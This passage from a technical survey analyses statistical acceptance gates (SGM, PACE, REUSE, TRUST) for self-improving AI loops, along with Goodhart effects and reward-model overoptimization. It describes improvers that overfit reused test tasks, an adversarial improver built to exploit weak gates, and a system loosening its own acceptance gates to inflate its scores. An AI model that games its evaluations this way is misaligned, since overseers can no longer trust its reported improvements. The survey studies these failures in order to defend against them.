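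The 5% level also applies to each comparison separately. Out of 99 useless proposals, a gate that retests the incumbent each time will accept about five. To keep the chance of any false acceptance over the whole run below 5%, the designers could divide the 5% equally among the 99 comparisons, but they would then need to test each version on about 21,000 tasks.

### Hill climbing with noisy comparisons

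Research on evolutionary algorithms shows how such mistakes add up over a long search. The algorithm from the previous section, called the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm, works in nearly the same way as a greedy gate. It keeps one string of n bits and accepts a changed copy if it is no worse. OneMax is an easier test problem than LeadingOnes because it counts all the ones in the string, wherever they are.

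Stefan Droste analysed this algorithm on OneMax in 2004, with fresh scoring in every round and the same one-bit noise, which occurs with probability p. *Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms in Dynamic and Stochastic Environments* (2018), a survey, reports his result that the expected time to find the best string is polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of n, if and only if p is at most of the order of (log n)/n. For 100 bits, (log n)/n is 0.046, or about one evaluation in 22, compared with 0.0005 for the corresponding limit on LeadingOnes. Neither result specifies the constant factor that multiplies these values.

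A rough calculation explains the limit. Suppose the algorithm flips one random bit per round, and k zeros remain. It proposes an improvement with probability k/n. Nearly all its other proposals lose a one, and the gate accepts such a proposal if noise has just lowered the incumbent's score, which happens in about a fraction p of rounds. Gains and losses therefore balance when about pn zeros remain. From there, the algorithm needs a run of luck to reach the perfect string, and the waiting time grows exponentially with the number of zeros at the balance point. The waiting time is therefore polynomial in n if this number is of the order of log n, but not if it grows faster.

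With 1,000 bits and noise in 5% of evaluations, the balance point is at about 45 zeros. The search would practically never find the perfect string, but it would hold one more than 95% correct. The theorem makes noise look more destructive than it is for designers who only need a good system, not the best possible one.

The limit depends little on how the noise flips bits. *Running Time Analysis of the (1+1)-EA for OneMax and LeadingOnes* (2017) considers noise that occurs with probability p and then flips each bit with probability 1/n. The limit is again on the order of (log n)/n, and the expected running time becomes exponential when nearly every evaluation is noisy.

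Test scores are more like OneMax with a random number added to the count of ones. If this noise follows a bell curve, then according to the 2018 survey, the expected time for n bits is polynomial when the variance is at most 1/(4 log n), and stops being polynomial when the variance exceeds this value by any constant factor. For 100 bits, the standard deviation must be below about 0.23, less than a quarter of what a single bit adds to the count. If the same ratio held for an agent whose changes are worth 2 points each, the chance error would have to be below 0.47 points, which takes about 11,000 tasks per version. An AI system is not a string of bits, so this comparison gives only a sense of scale. It is most relevant to a system near its peak, where most changes do harm.

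Averaging m independent evaluations of a string divides the noise variance by m, so about 4σ² log n evaluations per string can bring noise with variance σ² below this limit. With 100 bits and a standard deviation of 5, that is about 460 per string. Each round then takes about 460 times as many evaluations, but the search's expected time remains polynomial. For an AI system, the repeated evaluations would have to include new tasks.

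Re-scoring the incumbent in each round, without averaging the scores, did great harm on LeadingOnes but can help elsewhere. Antipov and Doerr cite an ant-colony algorithm, which builds solutions from the traces of earlier good ones, searching for shortest paths when the path lengths vary at random. The algorithm is very robust with re-scoring but essentially cannot solve the problem without it. This may be because one lucky measurement can make a poor path look unbeatable, and the algorithm then keeps reinforcing that path.

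Testing several candidates per round can also help. According to *Already Moderate Population Sizes Provably Yield Strong Robustness to Noise* (2024), simple algorithms such as the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm usually tolerate no more than one noisy evaluation per n/log n rounds. The paper proves that algorithms testing a moderate number of candidates per round have a runtime bound of order n log n on the OneMax benchmark, which no algorithm of this general type can beat even without noise.

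This remedy may not carry over to self-improving AI. When a string is nearly all ones, flipping a random bit almost always lowers its score, so a string with a high score was probably scored without a flip. But when an AI is scored on a set of tasks, chance errors raise its score as often as they lower it. The candidate with the highest score is then likely to be one whose score was raised by noise, and a larger population increases this overestimate, known as the winner's curse.

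### Accepting worse candidates on purpose

Simulated annealing is a search method that sometimes accepts a worse candidate to escape local optima. It accepts a loss of size d with probability e^(−d/T), where the temperature T falls gradually towards zero. If the scores are exact and T falls slowly enough, the search converges to the best solution.

Noise can keep simulated annealing from converging if the noise stays constant while the temperature falls. Suppose the search compares two versions on 100 new tasks each, near a success rate of 50%. At a temperature close to zero, it accepts almost any candidate with a higher score and almost none with a lower one. But a candidate whose true success rate is 2 percentage points lower still scores higher 39% of the time, however low the temperature is. Walter Gutjahr and Georg Pflug proved in 1996 that annealing with noisy costs converges for certain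 kinds of noise if the noise shrinks fast enough as the search proceeds.

For a self-improvement loop, this would mean using more tasks in later rounds. Cutting the 39% to 1% takes about 6,800 tasks per version, and cutting it to 0.1% takes about 12,000. Most of the testing would therefore happen near the end of the run, when the remaining improvements are likely to be small and a false acceptance could undo the most work.

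### Why the system's flexibility needs a limit

The null loop tests a known number of candidates. A self-improving system can also change the kinds of candidates it can produce, which affects how far we can trust its scores.

Suppose a designer lists M possible versions before drawing any tasks, and wants 95% confidence that every version's measured score is within 5 percentage points of its true score. Hoeffding's inequality shows that ln(40M)/0.005 independent tasks are enough. This is about 1,700 tasks for 100 versions, and only about 3,500 for a million. But the list must include every version the loop could reach, because the scores determine which versions it produces next. If a version consists of up to 10,000 characters of instructions and code, from an alphabet of 100 symbols, the formula gives about 9 million tasks.

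If there is no limit on the number of versions, the VC dimension can take the place of ln M. This is how Wang and colleagues prove that learning guarantees survive self-modification under the fixed limit described in the previous section. When the VC dimension of everything the system can become is at most K, then with probability at least 1 − δ, no reachable predictor's error rate on n examples differs from its true error rate by more than

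ε = c × √((K + ln(1/δ))/n)

where c is a constant. This covers all reachable predictors at once, so it doesn't matter which of them the loop visits, in what order, or after how many rounds. With enough examples, a high score is evidence of real skill even if the loop searched hard for it.

If the dimension has no limit, then for any number of examples, there is a set of that size on which some reachable predictor scores perfectly, whatever the correct answers are. No number of examples can then guarantee learning for every possible source of data.

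Wang and colleagues apply the limit to the union of everything that the loop's decision rule could lead it to accept. Limiting each version separately does not solve the problem, because a single fixed program gives one answer to each question and so already has no flexibility, with a VC dimension of zero. A loop that can reach any program can still fit any set of answers.

They turn the theorem into a rule with two gates. The first admits a candidate only if it belongs to a family with VC dimension at most K, which the designers must fix before they look at the validation data. The second requires the candidate's measured error rate to be at least 2ε + τ lower than the incumbent's, where τ is a margin the designers choose. Each measurement can be wrong by at most ε, so every accepted change lowers the true error rate by at least τ. This limits the number of accepted changes. If the error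 rate starts at 40% and the best predictor in the family has an error rate of 10%, a τ of 2 percentage points allows at most 15 changes.

Every round can use the same validation data, as long as neither the family nor the thresholds depend on it. But the rule is very cautious. With K = 20, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 validation examples, ε is 4.8 points if the unspecified constant c is 1, so a candidate would have to lead by 9.6 points plus the margin. Reducing the 9.6 points to 1 point would take about 920,000 examples.

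The rule is this cautious because it must hold for the worst possible source of data. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that modern neural networks often do far better than such bounds predict, and they do not claim that a highly flexible system must fail. The rule also assumes independent examples from an unchanging source, which may not hold for an agent that helps choose its own tasks. Estimating K for a system that changes its model, tools and memory together is an open problem. The rule also protects the system only while the gates stay in force. A system that can edit its own gates may raise its measured utility by loosening them, so Wang and colleagues require that the gates either remain fixed or allow only changes that preserve the limit.

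## Acceptance rules that demand statistical evidence

The two-gate rule of Wang and colleagues has to cover every version the loop could reach, so it requires a lead of almost 10 points even on 10,000 examples. Since 2025, researchers have proposed gates that can accept smaller leads. These gates treat each proposed change as a hypothesis to test and limit how often the loop accepts a change that does not help. Four such gates, SGM, PACE, REUSE and TRUST, differ in which errors they limit and how they handle test tasks that the loop reuses.

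### Where false acceptances come from

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, trace false acceptances to three sources:

- *Selection within a round.* A gate that tests eight candidates and takes the best one favours those with lucky scores (the winner's curse).
- *Repeated testing.* Errors add up over a run. With a 5% error level and 100 useless candidates, the chance of at least one false acceptance is 99.4%.
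- *Adaptive dependence.* The improver learns how earlier candidates did on the test tasks and designs later ones accordingly, so they come to fit those particular tasks.

Selection and repetition cause errors even if every round uses new tasks. Designers can correct for both by demanding stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. That correction does not work for adaptive dependence, which arises only when the loop reuses tasks.

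Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions, and a system that knows nothing about them submits 99 random answer sheets. The best sheet will have about 62 correct answers, through selection alone. Suppose the system then learns whether each sheet scored above or below 50. It reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below 50, which raises the average across all 99 sheets to about 54, and makes a final sheet from the majority answer to each question. The final sheet will have about 79 correct answers, but the same method would do no better than chance on new questions. Because 79 is almost six standard deviations above chance, the result would pass even a significance test corrected for a million comparisons.

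The improver in this example overfit even though it saw only one yes-or-no signal per sheet. A loop that reveals only its decisions, not its scores, can therefore still overfit.

Two methods proposed in 2015 restrict the information that a test set reveals. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues described a reusable holdout, which allows access to the test data only through a procedure that limits how much the answers reveal, for example by adding noise. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed the Ladder, a leaderboard that releases a new score only if a submission clearly beats the best one so far. With the Ladder, nearly all of the 99 answer sheets would give the improver no useful information.

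Overfitting to real benchmarks is often milder than the worst case suggests. Sun and colleagues cite several studies that found this, including a 2019 meta-analysis of overfitting in machine learning. In one of their own experiments, a greedy loop tested up to eight candidates in each of 200 rounds on the same 2,000 examples, and its improver received the scores. By the end, the loop had overstated its total gain of about 7 points by only 0.43 points. However, this improver could choose only among ordinary settings for two kinds of classifier, which left it much less room to memorise the test than an improver that writes its own code would have.

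### Counting only the disagreements

All four gates run the incumbent and the candidate under matching conditions, usually on the same tasks, and compare the results pair by pair. If tasks are scored pass or fail, ties are no evidence of which version is better. A candidate that is no better than the incumbent has at most a one-half chance of winning each task where the two results differ. Its chance of winning at least 9 out of 10 such tasks is therefore at most 11/1,024, or about 1%. This calculation is called a sign test, and the 1% is the p-value for 9 wins out of 10.

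Testing both versions on the same tasks can greatly reduce the number of tasks needed. If their results differ on 10% of the tasks, about 1,500 tasks are enough to detect a gain of 2 points, compared with the 7,700 per version calculated earlier for separate tasks.

### SGM: one error budget for the whole run

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *SGM*, describe a "Statistical Gödel Machine", which replaces Schmidhuber's requirement of a proof with a requirement of statistical confidence. The designers choose an error budget δ for the whole run, such as 10%, and each round t gets a share δₜ of it. The shares can be equal, or they can shrink in proportion to 1/t. The gate then works in three steps:

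1. It runs both versions under n matched conditions, for example with the same random seeds, and records the difference in score each time.
2. It subtracts a safety margin of (b − a) × √(ln(1/δₜ)/(2n)) from the average difference, where a and b are the smallest and largest differences possible.
3. It accepts the candidate if the result is still above zero.

Hoeffding's inequality implies that a candidate no better than the incumbent passes with probability at most δₜ. Since the shares add up to δ, the chance of any false acceptance in the whole run is at most δ. This guarantee requires that the differences are independent and come from an unchanging source, and that the candidate does not depend on the data used to test it. It therefore does not cover a loop that keeps reusing its tasks.

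Wu and colleagues tested the gate mainly on changes to the training settings of fairly small models. In ten rounds on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, the gate accepted one change, which raised average accuracy from 56.05% to 61.56% over 30 paired training runs. On a larger image collection, one change looked 2.9 points better in a short test with four seeds but 4 points worse in a longer test with twelve seeds, and the gate rejected it. This reversal may not be due to chance alone, because the second test also trained each model for more than twice as long.

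### PACE: betting on the disagreements

SGM's safety margin assumes that the number of comparisons is fixed in advance. ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, instead uses a test that can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. It works like a series of bets:

1. The gate starts with a wealth of 1.
2. It runs both versions on a task and moves on if they tie.
3. If they disagree, it bets half of its wealth on the candidate. A win multiplies the wealth by 1.5, and a loss multiplies it by 0.5.
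4. It accepts the candidate once the wealth reaches 20, and rejects it if the tasks run out first.

The wealth reaches 17.1 after seven straight wins and 25.6 after eight, so eight are enough. With one loss, the candidate needs ten wins.

The threshold of 20 corresponds to a 5% error level. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, every bet is fair at best, so the gambler's average wealth cannot rise above 1. A gambler who stops on reaching 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of getting there, since a higher chance would push the average above 1. This holds however long the gambler plays, so the gate may check the wealth after every task. The wealth is what statisticians call an e-value, a quantity that is never negative and whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true.

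The size of the bet affects which improvements the gate can detect. Suppose the two versions disagree on 10% of tasks and the candidate wins 60% of those disagreements, a true gain of 2 percentage points. With a bet of half the wealth, the losses outweigh the wins and the wealth tends to shrink, so the gate would accept this candidate less than half the time even with unlimited tasks. With a bet of one fifth, the wealth would typically reach 20 after about 150 disagreements, or 1,500 tasks.

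PACE's guarantee applies to one candidate at a time, so false acceptances can still add up over a run. ZayxShawn does not claim that the guarantee covers the effect of earlier test results on later candidates, and leaves that question to experiments. Wu and colleagues also have a betting version, which is meant to cover the whole run but carries the wealth over from one candidate to the next. As written, their proof works only if no candidate is truly better. Once a real improvement has raised the wealth above the threshold, a useless successor could be accepted because of its predecessor's evidence. PACE avoids this by resetting the wealth to 1 for each candidate.

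ZayxShawn tested PACE on small Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The loop edited only the model's standing instructions and scored each version on the same 40 school mathematics problems. An accepted change counted as false if it did not raise accuracy in an audit on 120 other problems. In one experiment, the initial instructions included a harmful line, so removing it brought a large real gain. In another, no large gain was available, and the models answered with some randomness.

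| Model size | Large real gain available? | Greedy: accepted per run | Greedy: share false | Greedy: change in accuracy (points) | PACE: accepted per run | PACE: change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | Yes | 3.4 | 42% | +57 | 1.0 | +57 |
| 3 billion | Yes | 3.0 | 30% | +54 | 1.0 | +74 |
| 0.5 billion | No | 20.7 | 82% | −5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1.5 billion | No | 15.3 | 72% | −3 | 0.3 | −1 |
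| 3 billion | No | 13.3 | 100% | 0 | 0.0 | 0 |

When no large gain was available, the greedy loop kept changing itself, much like the null loop of Chen and colleagues. This hurt accuracy most clearly in the smallest model. When a large gain was available, the loop achieved it with both gates, but with the 3-billion model the greedy results varied widely between runs (a standard deviation of 30 points, compared with 4 for PACE). These averages come from only three to five runs, and ZayxShawn regards the 20-point gap between the two gates as within the noise.

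The experiment was also easy for a strict gate. To reach a wealth of 20, a candidate needs at least eight more wins than losses, or a lead of 20 percentage points on 40 problems. A gain of 57 points easily exceeds that threshold, while the small effects of useless edits almost never do. When ZayxShawn planted a milder flaw, whose removal raised the score by about 18 points, the greedy gate gained 18 points on average and PACE only 14, although 17% of the changes the greedy gate accepted were false.

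### REUSE: an error budget for every possible history

REUSE, the gate that Sun and colleagues propose, deals directly with adaptive dependence. The improver may freely study a separate set of development data, but it learns only one thing about the test tasks, which is which candidate, if any, the gate accepted in each round.

As the answer sheets showed, such decisions still carry information, but the amount can be counted. Suppose each round has one candidate and everything else that influences the improver is fixed, including the development data and its random choices. Its proposal in round 3 then depends only on whether the gate accepted the proposals in rounds 1 and 2. There are four possible histories, and each leads to one comparison. The test tasks don't influence these comparisons in any other way, so an ordinary statistical test is valid for each. If the gate divides its error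 budget for round 3 among all four, the total chance of a mistake stays within the budget, whichever history occurs.

In general, if there are K candidates per round and the loop has accepted p changes before round t, the number of possible histories is C(t − 1, p) × K^p. The first factor is the number of ways to choose p rounds out of t − 1. Each comparison gets an error share of

δ = α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p+1)]

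where α is the error level for the whole run. The terms in t and p make the shares add up to no more than α even if the run never ends. The gate spends half of each share on a sign test and the other half on a lower bound for the size of the gain. It adds up these lower bounds as the run proceeds, which gives the designers a figure for the total improvement that they can trust at the same confidence level.

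For large test sets, the smallest gain that the gate can reliably detect is about

√(2d × ln(2/δ)/n)

where n is the number of test tasks and d is the share of tasks on which the two versions disagree. The table uses 2,000 tasks, one candidate per round, 10% disagreement and an error level of 5%.

| Round | Changes accepted so far | Possible histories | Error share for the comparison | Smallest detectable gain (points) |
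|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 in 80 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 2 | 36 | 1 in 950,000 | 3.8 |
| 200 | 3 | 1.3 million | 1 in 21 trillion | 5.6 |

(With 2,000 tasks, a candidate with exactly this advantage passes roughly 70% of the time.)

The error share falls enormously, but the required gain grows only with the square root of a logarithm. The required gain becomes too large to reach if the gate reveals a lot of information. In the answer-sheet example, 99 yes-or-no signals allow 2⁹⁹ histories. If a gate divided a 5% error budget among them, even a perfect score on the 100 questions would not be strong enough evidence.

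Some increase of this kind is unavoidable, at least for a broad class of gates that compare a test statistic with a threshold. Sun and colleagues prove this by constructing an improver that exploits any such gate whose threshold rises too slowly. In each round, the improver attaches a random, useless feature to a tiny real improvement, adjusted so that the gate accepts the candidate only if the feature happens to do well on the test tasks. After many rounds, the gate's decisions show which useless features do well on those tasks. The improver then combines these features in one candidate that has no real advantage, and the gate accepts it. The proof uses continuous scores, so it does not establish the same limit for every pass-or-fail test.

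REUSE guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − α, every change accepted in the whole run is a real improvement. The guarantee holds only if the test tasks are a random sample of the tasks that matter and play no part in development. A public benchmark may fail the second condition, because the improver's language model may have seen the answers during training.

In the experiment, a language model with 7 billion parameters adjusted a program that predicts the type of forest on a plot of land. Each loop ran for 200 rounds, with 30 runs for each size of test set. Sun and colleagues called an acceptance false if accuracy did not rise on 50,000 other examples. The first three columns of results are for 2,000 test examples:

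| Gate | Accepted per run | Share false | Final true gain (points) | Final true gain with 10,000 test examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, best of eight candidates | 13.0 | 19% | 7.04 | 7.19 |
| Greedy, with a population of good versions | 14.3 | 20.7% | 6.72 | 6.85 |
| 5% test for each candidate, in the style of PACE | 6.4 | 2% | 6.45 | 7.23 |
| 5% divided equally over all 1,600 comparisons | 1.3 | 0% | 2.35 | 6.90 |
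| REUSE | 3.2 | 0% | 7.02 | 7.19 |

REUSE made no false acceptances with either size of test set, but its final gain was no larger than the best greedy loop's. Most of the greedy loop's mistakes must therefore have been small. Some may not have been mistakes. If two versions disagree on 5% of the 50,000 examples, the measured difference between them has a standard error of 0.1 points, so a tiny real improvement can look like a loss.

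REUSE's large advantage over the equally divided budget probably does not come from the gate alone. Its gate is more lenient in the early rounds, but by round 20 it requires stronger evidence than the equal division. Only REUSE also kept a draft version, which REUSE could update with development data before submitting it to the gate. This allows several small improvements to add up to one large enough to detect. The comparison doesn't show how the other gates would have done with a draft version.

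### TRUST: limiting the share of harmful changes

A gate that must avoid even one mistake over a long run will reject many good candidates. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) relaxes this demand with a gate called TRUST, which limits the expected share of harmful changes among those accepted. In the main experiments, that limit is 30%, and a change counts as harmful only if it lowers the true score by 10 points or more.

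TRUST divides this 30% among the rounds, so an equal division over 30 rounds gives each round 1%. The gate multiplies this by one more than the number of changes accepted so far, because a limit on the share of acceptances that are wrong permits more errors as acceptances accumulate. The error level is 1% at first, which requires a wealth of 100 in a betting test like PACE's. After three acceptances it is 4%, and a wealth of 25 is enough. A language model can assign more of the 30% to candidates that look promising. It has to do this before the test, so the guarantee holds even if its judgement is poor.

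TRUST bets against the hypothesis that the candidate is at least 10 points worse, so a tie counts slightly in the candidate's favour. In the first round, 40 ties in a row would raise the wealth to about 9. TRUST also averages the results of four bet sizes, from 10% to 75% of the wealth, which reduces the risk that a single bet size is too large or too small for the candidate's advantage.

TRUST raises the threshold for each task according to the probability that the loop has used it before. The size of this correction is an assumption. In the main experiments, the guarantee holds only if a candidate that is truly 10 points worse looks at least 8 points worse on average on reused tasks. Gao and colleagues did not check whether this was true, and they acknowledge that they have no method for finding the right correction from data. The assumption matters for most of the run because each round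 draws 40 tasks from a pool of 200, so after ten rounds the loop has used almost 90% of them.

Gao and colleagues compared the gates on two question-answering tests, HotpotQA and DROP, and on APPS, a set of programming problems. They used two recent language models, did five runs of 30 rounds in each setting, and measured the final gain in points on 300 separate test tasks.

| Benchmark and model | Greedy | PACE | SGM (Hoeffding version) | TRUST |
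|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 7.9 | 10.2 | 0 | 11.6 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen-3.8-Flash | 20.7 | 26.4 | 5.8 | 27.7 |
| DROP, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 36.2 | 29.7 | 0 | 31.5 |
| DROP, Qwen-3.8-Flash | 15.2 | 13.2 | 0 | 17.2 |
| APPS, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33.9 | 28.7 | 0 | 34.6 |
| APPS, Qwen-3.8-Flash | 28.0 | 26.2 | 10.8 | 26.5 |
| Average gain | 23.6 | 22.4 | 2.8 | 24.8 |
| Average share of accepted changes that brought no improvement | 45.59% | 1.1% | 0% | 2.78% |

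The guarantee concerns only losses of 10 points or more, so the fall from 45.59% to 2.78% does not test it directly. A run in which every accepted change lost 9 points would still satisfy the guarantee. In practice, TRUST did much better than the guarantee requires. Only two of its 30 runs included any change that failed to improve the test score. PACE, which has no guarantee for the whole run, had an even lower share of such changes but gained less than TRUST in all six settings.

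The SGM gates accepted almost no changes. The Hoeffding version accepted three changes in total across 30 runs, and a version based on Bernstein's inequality, which takes the variance of the scores into account, accepted none. Although Gao and colleagues gave SGM a generous error budget of 50%, the gates still required very large improvements. With 40 tasks and score differences between −1 and 1, the Hoeffding margin is 32 points in the first round and 52 in the last. The Bernstein margin is at least 48 points in the first round and about 99 in the last. Hardly any single change could improve the score by that much. SGM needs either far more test tasks or a more sensitive test, such as the sign test in REUSE, which exploits the fact that most pairs tie.

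TRUST's correction for reuse appears to help, although the evidence comes from one setting, HotpotQA with the DeepSeek model. The share of accepted changes that brought no improvement was 23.33% without the correction, 10% with the standard correction and zero with one three times as large. The standard correction also gave the largest final gain, but it beat no correction by only 0.6 points, less than the standard error.

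### Fewer mistakes, but not always more progress

The greedy gate still achieved the larger final gain in two of the six settings, DROP with the DeepSeek model and APPS with the Qwen model. It makes many more false acceptances than TRUST but misses fewer real improvements. Depending on the setting, it accepted 38% to 60% of the truly better candidates, while TRUST accepted 11% to 21%. A loop can still make progress despite many false acceptances if improvements are common and the mistakes are small.

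The statistical gates have a clearer advantage in reliability. Gao and colleagues measured the largest fall in test score from any earlier point in a run, which averaged 5.0 points for the greedy gate and 0.05 for TRUST. Reliability matters most if a deployed system updates itself continuously or if a bad change is hard to undo. A laboratory that can return to any earlier version and test the final candidates on new tasks has less need to prevent every temporary loss.

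The PACE and TRUST experiments both started from agents with planted flaws, so large improvements were available, and even a strict gate can detect those. A mature system may have only improvements of a point or less left. With 2,000 tasks and 10% disagreement, REUSE would reject nearly all such improvements unless the improver could first combine several into one candidate. The gates would then keep the system from getting worse but do little to help it improve.

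The measured error rates also come from a narrow range of systems. PACE edited the instructions of small models, REUSE tuned a forest classifier, and SGM's tests mostly concerned training settings. TRUST used stronger models but changed only the scaffold around them. Each gate's inventors tested it themselves and chose the settings for the gates they compared it with. For instance, the "PACE-style" gate in the REUSE experiment used a fixed number of examples and lacked the betting and early stopping that define PACE. The finding that greedy gates accept many useless changes is better supported than any ranking of the alternatives, because it appears in three separate sets of experiments and agrees with the theory of the null loop.

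### More evidence for a biased score

None of these gates corrects a biased score, because each tests whether the candidate's average score is higher, not whether the candidate is better at the designers' task. In the software agent example, the flawed checker gives the worse candidate an average score 2 points higher than the incumbent's, and no statistical test of the scores can distinguish this lead from a real improvement.

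Adding tasks makes the mistake more likely. If the two versions disagree on 10% of tasks, REUSE would accept the worse candidate in the first round about one time in ten with 500 tasks, but almost every time with 10,000. An audit on new tasks would confirm the false gain if it used the same checker. The experiments with the four gates could not reveal this problem because they all scored the systems by known answers, test cases or fixed formulas, and used the same measure to decide which acceptances were false.

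## How a biased score diverges from the goal as selection continues

The flawed checker in the software agent example gave the worse candidate four extra points in one comparison. A self-improvement loop makes such comparisons in every round, so it can repeatedly favor candidates that benefit from the same flaw. Whether the true score still rises depends on how the scoring errors vary among the candidates and whether better candidates tend to have larger or smaller errors.

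### How much of a gain is real

Suppose a judge grades written answers and gives longer ones extra credit, so that a version's score is the quality of its answers plus a length bonus. If quality and bonus vary independently among the candidates and both follow a bell curve, a candidate that scores s points above average is better in quality by an average of

s × a/(a + b)

where a is the variance of quality and b is the variance of the bonus. With equal spreads, half of the measured lead is real. If the bonus varies three times as much as quality, its variance is nine times as large, and only a tenth of the lead is real.

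The discount for lucky scores has the same form, but it shrinks as the test grows. Here, the share of the score gain that is real stays at one tenth no matter how many tasks the loop uses.

Suppose the loop keeps the best of ten edits in each round, and an edit typically changes quality by 1 point and the bonus by 3. The score then rises by 4.9 points per round and quality by 0.5. After 20 rounds, the score has risen by 97 points and quality by 10, so the score overstates the improvement by a factor of ten. With an unbiased judge, quality would have risen by 31 points, about three times as much.

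Length and quality may also be correlated. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, extend the formula to this case. If c is the covariance of quality and bonus, the real share becomes (a + c)/(a + b + 2c). When longer answers tend to be worse, c is negative, and the share can be negative. In the example with the threefold spread, a correlation of −0.5 gives a share of −7%, so quality falls by half a point when the score rises by 7. They prove that selection keeps raising quality if quality varies more than the error does. The share is then positive whatever the correlation.

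These formulas let quality rise forever, but most real measures of quality have a ceiling. An agent can't repair more than 100% of faults, for example. If quality can rise by only 10 points, the loop in the example reaches the ceiling after about 20 rounds. From then on, quality stays just below the ceiling and all further gains in the score come from length. The score still rises by about 4.5 points per round, compared with 4.9 before, so its curve would barely change when quality stopped improving.

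### Why rare, large errors matter most

Strong selection picks versions from the extreme end of the score distribution, called its tail. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) points out that a scorer can be accurate on typical outputs but wrong on the ones selected. The result of selecting from the tail depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

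The table gives the average quality of the versions that selection keeps under three kinds of error. Quality is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The error is independent of quality and has a standard deviation of 0.15 in every column.

| Versions kept, by score | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top 10% | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
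| Top 1% | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Top one in a million | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.51 |

(The chance of a power-law error larger than x falls in proportion to 1/x^2.5 here.)

Normally distributed errors become rare so quickly as their size increases that a very high score is strong evidence of high quality. Exponentially distributed errors become rarer by the same factor with each equal increase in size, so once a score exceeds what perfect quality alone could produce, a higher score gives no further information about quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that average quality then stays constant as the score rises, which is their weak form of Goodhart's law.

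If the errors follow a power law, very large errors are not much rarer than large ones. To score 5, a perfect version needs an error of 4 and a worthless version needs an error of 5, but an error of 4 is only 1.7 times as likely. Quality therefore has little effect on which versions reach a high score, and the average quality of the selected versions falls back towards 0.5, which is the strong form of Goodhart's law.

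A designer could easily miss the difference, because the correlation between score and quality is 0.89 in every column and the power-law error looks the least harmful of the three when the loop keeps the top 10%.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves more general versions of these results for errors that are independent of quality. If the probability of large errors falls faster than any exponential as their size grows, and quality has no upper limit, strong enough selection raises average quality without limit. If the error has a heavy tail, meaning this probability falls more slowly than any exponential, and the tail of quality is sufficiently lighter, average quality returns to its level without selection as selection strengthens. The paper calls this second outcome catastrophic Goodhart.

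The score can still track quality when quality has a heavier tail than error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that in this case, if both follow power laws, the correlation between score and quality among the top versions approaches 1. This could describe a search for rare breakthroughs, if the largest real gains are much larger than any error in measuring them.

### When the error depends on quality

Selection can push average quality below what random choice would give only if the score's error depends on quality. If the error is independent of quality, a better version is at least as likely as a worse one to pass any score threshold, however heavy the error's tail.

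El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an extreme case in which the error has zero mean and the same variance at every level of quality, but very large errors are more common among worse versions. The highest scores therefore go to worse versions, and as selection continues, the average quality of the selected versions falls without limit.

They also simulate a recommender system that shows a user a series of items and adjusts them in response to feedback, while the user's stated preferences drift towards whatever the system has shown. The measure underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 systems with different step sizes, the measure has a correlation of 0.8 with the goal, but the system that ranks highest on the measure achieves a goal value of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best one. The example is artificial, but it shows that a measure can correlate well with the goal across all candidates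 and still rank a very poor one first.

Light tails are not enough for safety if the error depends on quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a judge is exactly right about very good and very bad versions but makes large normal errors about those within one standard deviation of the average. Its errors still average zero at every level of quality. The highest scores go almost entirely to middling versions, so selection can never raise average quality by more than one standard deviation. (Kwa and colleagues put the limit at zero, but it is one standard deviation, because the better of the middling versions need slightly less luck.)

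Designers who train language models on a learned score often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. They measure this distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models assign to each output. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty may fail when scores have a heavy tail. Suppose the original model produces an output with a scoring error above a million points with probability 10⁻¹⁸. If training raises that probability to 1 in 100,000 and otherwise leaves the model unchanged, the average score rises by more than 10 points, though the other answers are no better. The KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.0003, so the penalty barely increases.

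Kwa and colleagues tested whether real scorers have such tails by examining two reward models, which are networks trained to predict human ratings. One reward model's scores for 16,000 answers from a chat model roughly followed a bell curve. The evidence from random text was less clear. They also searched for inputs with extreme scores and found none that would make the penalty fail, but they could search only a tiny part of all possible inputs. They think errors in practice probably do depend on quality.

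### The rise and fall of true reward

The best-known measurements of this effect come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller proxy models to predict its ratings. They then applied best-of-n selection, in which a language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. The gold reward of the chosen answers, relative to no selection, followed the curve

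R = d(a − bd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the selected answers and the original model's answers, and a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The slope of the curve is a − 2bd, so the true reward peaks at d = a/2b and falls from there on.

With a = 1 and b = 0.1, the peak is at d = 5, where R is 2.5, and all the gains are gone at d = 10. The selection needed to get there is enormous:

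| Answers to choose from (n) | d | True reward R |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 1.04 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 1.84 |
| 1 million | 3.6 | 2.30 |
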